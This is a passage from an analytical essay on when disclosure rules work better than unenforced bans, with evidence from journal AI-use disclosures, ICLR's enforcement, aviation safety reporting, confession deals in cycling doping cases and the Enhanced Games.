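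An admission, on the other hand, needs no checking, since people rarely confess falsely to something that will hurt them. Students can therefore easily convince a teacher of what counts against them, but not of what counts in their favour. The apple seller can convince buyers of the fact he wants them to know, because they can check it.

Suppose 40 students in a class of 100 write their essays unaided, 45 use AI and say so, and 15 use it and keep quiet. About 27 percent of the 55 silent students used AI. A teacher who followed the apple buyers and assumed the worst about silence would mark down the 40 who worked unaided along with the 15 who didn't. Those 40 would have no way to prove they hadn't used AI, and if the teacher took more marks off for silence than for an admission, they would do better to use AI and say so.

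The teacher can sometimes replace the claim with one they can check. Grossman also considers sellers, such as carmakers, whose product quality nobody can verify, and finds that they can offer a warranty against something visible, such as a breakdown. A seller who offers less than a full warranty reveals that the product is poor. Similarly, a student can agree to answer questions about their essay in person. Their answers don't prove that they avoided AI, but the teacher can see whether they can explain the argument.

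### The conditions for disclosure

A disclosure rule is more likely to do better than an unenforced ban under these conditions:

- Admission costs users no more than hiding does, D ≤ p × F + k + L. If they face almost no chance of detection, the charge must be close to zero to reach the least scrupulous.
- Admission also leaves people better off than abstaining or leaving. In the worked example, this means a D of no more than 10.
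- Readers, employers and rivals don't impose a large cost of their own on people who disclose.
- Most people already break the ban, or it has driven many of them out. If conscience still holds most people back, a disclosure rule removes that restraint.
- The harm comes mainly from deception, so that people who know about the conduct can allow for it. A disclosure rule does little about a drug that damages its users, or an exercise that loses its point when a machine does it.
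- The rule asks a specific question that people can answer without guessing what it covers.
- The rule-maker can catch at least some false denials, or can ask for something that honest people are able to show.

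## Disclosure rules in practice

Scientific publishing is the largest current test of these conditions, because most leading journals let authors use AI but ask them to say so.

### How often authors admit to using AI

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, classified the policies of 5,114 journals. They found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 prohibited AI and two allowed it without disclosure, while the rest had no policy. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI use.

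Other researchers have counted what authors declare about AI when they submit a paper. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covered the 13 medical journals of the JAMA Network, which asked authors about AI. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) covered 49 BMJ Group journals, which made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) extracted disclosure statements from papers submitted to ICLR and papers accepted by EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

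| Where | When | Papers | Share disclosing AI use (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading journals in all fields | Since 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1 |
| JAMA Network | September 2023 to May 2025 | 82,829 | 2.7 |
| BMJ Group | April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7 |
| EMNLP | 2025 | 3,216 | 40 |
| ICLR | 2026 | 19,525 | 64 |

Actual AI use was much higher than the journals' figures. Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector over submissions to ten cancer research journals and found AI-written text in 23 percent of abstracts from 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). Few of these flags are likely to be mistakes, because the same detector flagged only 0.2 percent of abstracts from before ChatGPT. The publisher of the ten journals required disclosure, but fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use, according to Price (2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated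 Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*). If that means a quarter of those who used AI, under 6 percent of submissions came with a disclosure, about the same rate as at the BMJ Group.

He and Bu estimated a wider gap, with about 40 papers showing signs of AI use in early 2025 for every one that disclosed it. They probably missed some disclosures, because they searched only the methods and acknowledgements, while many journals ask for a statement just before the references. Surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers say they use AI also overstate the gap, since a researcher who uses AI may not have used it on a particular paper.

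A written policy on AI use seems to achieve little unless the journal also asks authors whether they used AI. In He and Bu's data, AI-style text spread just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70 percent of all the journals had one. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026), which covers 1.8 million articles, found disclosures in 3.7 percent of those published in 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks authors for a separate declaration.

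Disclosure rules don't help much when an honest answer would be an admission of misconduct. The JAMA Network requires reviewers to declare AI use, although its guidance forbids some uses, and even at the journal with the highest rate only 0.9 percent did. Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML reviewers anonymously, rather than using a form with their names on it, and found that 22.5 percent of those banned from using AI had used it. The difference in fields is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

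### What ICLR could enforce

ICLR's high rate may partly reflect a threat of rejection. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model and warned that it might reject papers without review if they didn't. But the organisers couldn't reliably identify undisclosed use. ICLR later said it would use detectors only to choose which papers to examine, and would act only on concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

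ICLR came to rely mainly on invented references as evidence of violations. ICLR (2026) describes a program that looked up every reference in bibliographic databases and on the web, after which at least three people checked each paper with a flagged reference. The conference rejected 779 papers in this early round, for violations of all kinds. About 7,000 submissions had no disclosure, so even if all 779 rejected papers had been among them, the conference would have rejected only 11 percent of that group. Some of those 7,000 submissions presumably involved no AI use.

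ICLR also rejected any paper with a confirmed invented reference, whether or not the authors had disclosed using AI. This mainly punished carelessness, because authors who checked their references could hide their AI use with almost no risk, and disclosure did not protect those who failed to check. With so little chance of detection, authors would disclose only if they had little to lose by it.

Authors mostly disclosed uses of AI that were unlikely to count against them. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5 percent of ICLR's disclosure statements mentioned editing the text, 16.1 percent mentioned code and 2.1 percent mentioned generating artificial data. The 109 computer scientists they surveyed thought it most necessary to disclose artificial data and much less necessary to disclose editing. Some of this difference is to be expected, because authors use AI more for editing. But an identical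 statement appeared in 95 unrelated submissions, so readers could learn almost nothing from it about any particular paper, and a detector flagged it as written by AI.

ICLR's disclosure rule for 2027 is more specific. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a section on AI use and lists the uses that authors must disclose, such as proposing hypotheses, helping with proofs and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosing help with grammar or references. The sample statement closely follows a template that Mohapatra and Pruthi had proposed.

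Authors' answers became more informative. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* examined the sections in 160 submissions and found none that denied using AI. In 61, authors reported help with the text at most, in 37 help with code, and in another 37 help with ideas or analysis. In 24, they reported that AI had done research tasks, such as running experiments, largely on its own. About six in ten therefore admitted to more than help with the text. The list of tasks probably contributed, but AI tools also improved over the year, so authors may have had more to admit.

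### What it costs to admit it

Admitting AI use can still harm an author's reputation. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and in each one people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. In some of these experiments, trust fell by 16 percent among students when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, by 18 percent among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and by 20 percent among clients when a graphic designer disclosed it (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

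Softer wording didn't prevent the loss of trust, even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. Making disclosure compulsory made no difference either. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that people saw those who disclosed as departing from normal practice, less committed and less authentic.

Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. This can give people a reason to admit it first, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a client's trust in a designer falls 20 points if the designer admits using AI and 40 points if someone else exposes it. Ignoring conscience and the effort of hiding it, the designer does better to keep quiet if the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. Schilke and Reimann (2025) suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust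 you less* that the threat of exposure can get people to disclose if employers enforce the rule strictly, for example with detectors.

The loss of trust may depend on the audience, and it may fade as AI use becomes ordinary. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* cites a 2026 study by Akpinar and others in which machine-learning experts compared human-written, AI-edited and AI-written abstracts. Experts who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, and they chose the AI-edited version most often. People in that field may no longer think less of a colleague for using AI to edit.

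Disclosing AI use beyond editing is riskier. The study that found that some AI reviewers mark down work by AI agents also simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rated every paper and only the top 27.4 percent got in. Three of the six AI reviewers tested marked such papers down. With those three, if only one author disclosed agent use, that author's chance of losing a place rose by 8 to 18 percentage points. Real conferences use several reviewers, most of them human, so the actual risk could be smaller or larger. Reviewers may have good reason to doubt experiments run by an AI, but their doubt affects only the authors who are honest about them.

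Publishers have done little to protect authors who disclose AI use. Li (2026) examined 15 policy documents from 10 publishers and conferences, including ICLR, in the preprint *AI Disclosure Without Protection*. Nine of the 10 organisations require disclosure and one bans AI-written text. Only Wiley tells authors that "AI use in manuscript development is not grounds for rejection", and this appears in its guidance for authors, not reviewers. None of the 10 has an appeal procedure for authors who think disclosure counted against them.

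Li wants every organisation to tell its reviewers not to penalise disclosure. That would probably help with reviewers who haven't thought about it, but it would be another rule that is hard to enforce, because a reviewer who dislikes AI can always find a different reason to reject the paper. Wiley's other measure, having authors disclose AI use in the cover letter, is stronger because only the editors see the letter, so reviewers can't hold the disclosure against them. However, readers never find out about the AI use.

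Disclosure also does nothing about harm that has little to do with deception. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) found that submissions to the journal Organization Science had risen by 42 percent since ChatGPT's release, almost entirely because of AI-written papers, while the quality of the writing had fallen. Editors have to read a poor paper before they can reject it, whether or not its authors say how they wrote it. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that disclosure doesn't solve the volume problem, though they also call AI bans unrealistic and harmful to research.

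### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American pilots have a disclosure scheme that makes it much less risky to admit a mistake. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who flies at the wrong altitude, for example, can send a confidential report to NASA, which removes the identifying details and has no power to punish pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, introduced the system after investigators of a 1974 airline crash found that people in aviation weren't sharing information about hazards, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association.

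The pilot gets two kinds of protection. First, the FAA may not use a report in any enforcement action, except for information about accidents and crimes, which the scheme excludes, according to the regulation quoted in NASA (2016). Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, perhaps from an air traffic controller, it can record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, as NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains. Flying, an aviation magazine, lists the conditions for this second protection: the pilot must have acted inadvertently, shown no lack of competence, sent the report within 10 days, and had no other violation in the previous five years.

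Suppose a pilot faces a 60-day suspension for a mistake and the FAA has a 5 percent chance of finding out. The expected penalty is three days without flying. Reporting the mistake takes a little time and reduces that to zero, so even a purely self-interested pilot should report it. The report works like insurance, so it becomes more valuable to the pilot as detection improves. A student who admits to using ChatGPT, however, usually risks a loss they would almost certainly have avoided by staying quiet.

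The exclusions stop the scheme from becoming permission to break the rules. A pilot who deliberately flies too low can't use a report to avoid suspension. Forgiving a deliberate breach may encourage another, a risk that doesn't arise with honest mistakes. This limits what others can copy from aviation, since riders took EPO on purpose and students know when they are using a chatbot.

Pilots use the scheme heavily. NASA (2017) counted more than 1,485,000 reports since it began, including 91,970 in 2016 alone. By then NASA had issued over 6,350 alert messages, about one for every 234 reports, which it says go to regulators and companies that can act on them. Staff can fix a confusing chart or a badly marked runway without knowing who misread it, so the reports remain useful after NASA removes the names. A teacher can't use an anonymous confession to decide which essays to mark down.

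The evidence that the scheme makes flying safer is weaker than the evidence that pilots use it. The alerts show that information reaches people who can act on it, but not how many accidents they prevented, and changes in aircraft, training and air traffic control since the 1970s make the scheme's effect hard to isolate. The reports also don't measure how often mistakes happen. The FAA warns that they cover only some incidents, so a rise in reports could mean more mistakes or more candour. It also warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence don't match the flight recorder data.

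### Shorter bans for cyclists who confessed

Cycling has kept its ban on doping but offered shorter suspensions to riders who confess or testify. In 2012 USADA gave six of Armstrong's former teammates six-month bans instead of the usual two years. They included George Hincapie, who had already retired, and Christian Vande Velde. The bans ran from September to the end of February, when there is little racing, though the riders also lost some of their past results.

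Leaving aside conscience and the effort of hiding, a rider who risks a two-year ban gains from confessing and accepting a six-month ban only if the chance of being caught is above 25 percent. At a 1 percent chance, the expected penalty for staying silent is about a week. By the time USADA interviewed its witnesses, the silence around Armstrong's team was already breaking down, and most of the witnesses probably faced a chance of exposure well above 25 percent.

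The commission that reported to the UCI in 2015 had much less to offer witnesses. It could also offer the possibility of a shorter ban, and it spoke to more than 170 people, but the only riders who volunteered were already suspended. A shorter ban would help them, but a rider whom nobody suspected faced almost no risk of punishment unless he confessed. Retired riders also had little use for a reduction.

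A sports body can shorten the ban of a rider who confesses, but it can't stop his team from dismissing him. Levi Leipheimer's Belgian team, Omega Pharma–Quick-Step, dismissed him within a week of the publication of the Armstrong evidence. Vande Velde and two other riders who had confessed kept their places on the team that Vaughters managed. Vaughters had confessed too, which would have made it hard for him to dismiss them.

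The riders' confessions were useful because they also described who supplied the drugs and how the team avoided the testers, and that evidence helped USADA punish people who hadn't confessed. Leniency of this kind helps enforce a ban rather than replacing it. A doper who keeps quiet has reason to worry that his teammates will testify first, which would make him more likely to be caught.

Some reductions in bans do much less to uncover doping. Since 2021, WADA's code has let an athlete facing a four-year ban take a year off it by promptly admitting the violation and accepting the punishment after being charged. This saves the authorities a hearing, but they already know about the violation.

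### The Enhanced Games

The Enhanced Games went further and allowed drugs that other competitions prohibit. On 24 May 2026, 42 athletes competed in swimming, sprinting and weightlifting in a purpose-built arena in Las Vegas. Farrant (2026) reports in *Inside the Enhanced Games* that each win was worth $250,000 and a world record another $1 million.

The athletes were unusually open about their drug use because it was allowed. Before the event, 36 of the 42 took part in a 12-week study of the drugs' safety, which the organisers published. According to Endurance Sportswire's *Inside the Enhanced Games doping test* (2026), about 62 percent were using at least three performance-enhancing drugs, half were using at least four, and only four of the 42 remained drug-free. Of those who took drugs, Farrant reports, 91 percent used testosterone, 79 percent human growth hormone, 62 percent stimulants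 and 41 percent EPO. To get similar information from ordinary elite athletes, researchers have to hide which question each person is answering.

It was an easy test, however, because athletes with the most to lose from admitting drug use presumably stayed away. The published shares also describe the whole group, so a viewer can't learn from them what the winner of a particular race had taken. Admitting drug use also still carried risks outside the event. The American sprinter Fred Kerley, who won the men's 100 metres and said he had taken nothing, intends to compete at the 2028 Olympics, according to Front Office Sports (2026). Nothing suggests that his statement was false. But an athlete who wants to return to a sport that bans doping still has the same reason to deny it, even at an event that allows it.

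Kerley was one of three athletes who won events after saying that they were drug-free. The times suggest that the opposition was weak, so these wins may not be strong evidence against the worked example, in which people who abstain under open permission lose to those who don't. Kerley ran 9.97 seconds, slower than his 9.81 at the Paris Olympics, in a race interrupted four times. Tristan Evelyn of Barbados won the women's race in 11.25 seconds, which would have eliminated her in the heats of the 2025 World Championships (LBC, 2026).

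Only one athlete, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev, beat a world record. He had taken banned drugs and wore a suit that ordinary competitions prohibit, and he swam 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds under the official record. The suit may account for all of that improvement of about 0.3 percent. One evening of races is weak evidence of how much the drugs help, especially as the organisers didn't compare the same athletes with and without them.

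Critics objected mainly to the danger. WADA called the event "immoral and dangerous". Rob Aughey, a sports scientist at Federation University Australia, told Farrant that competitors risked abnormal heart growth, kidney and liver damage, addiction and psychosis. Catherine Norton of the University of Limerick was most concerned about athletes combining drugs at high doses in an event that rewards them for going further. These harms do not depend on deception, so openness about the drugs does not remove them, though it may help doctors treat the athletes. The organisers plan to monitor the athletes for five years.

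Kagan Ducker of Curtin University saw some value in the information. He said scientists know little about how many of these drugs affect performance, partly because few people study drugs that sport bans. The data still call for caution, since The Journal (2026) reports that the company behind the Games sells many of the same substances to the public. Ducker also thought it unethical to offer this kind of money to athletes, many of whom earn little from their sport. An athlete who can't earn $250,000 any other way may accept a risk that nobody can yet measure.
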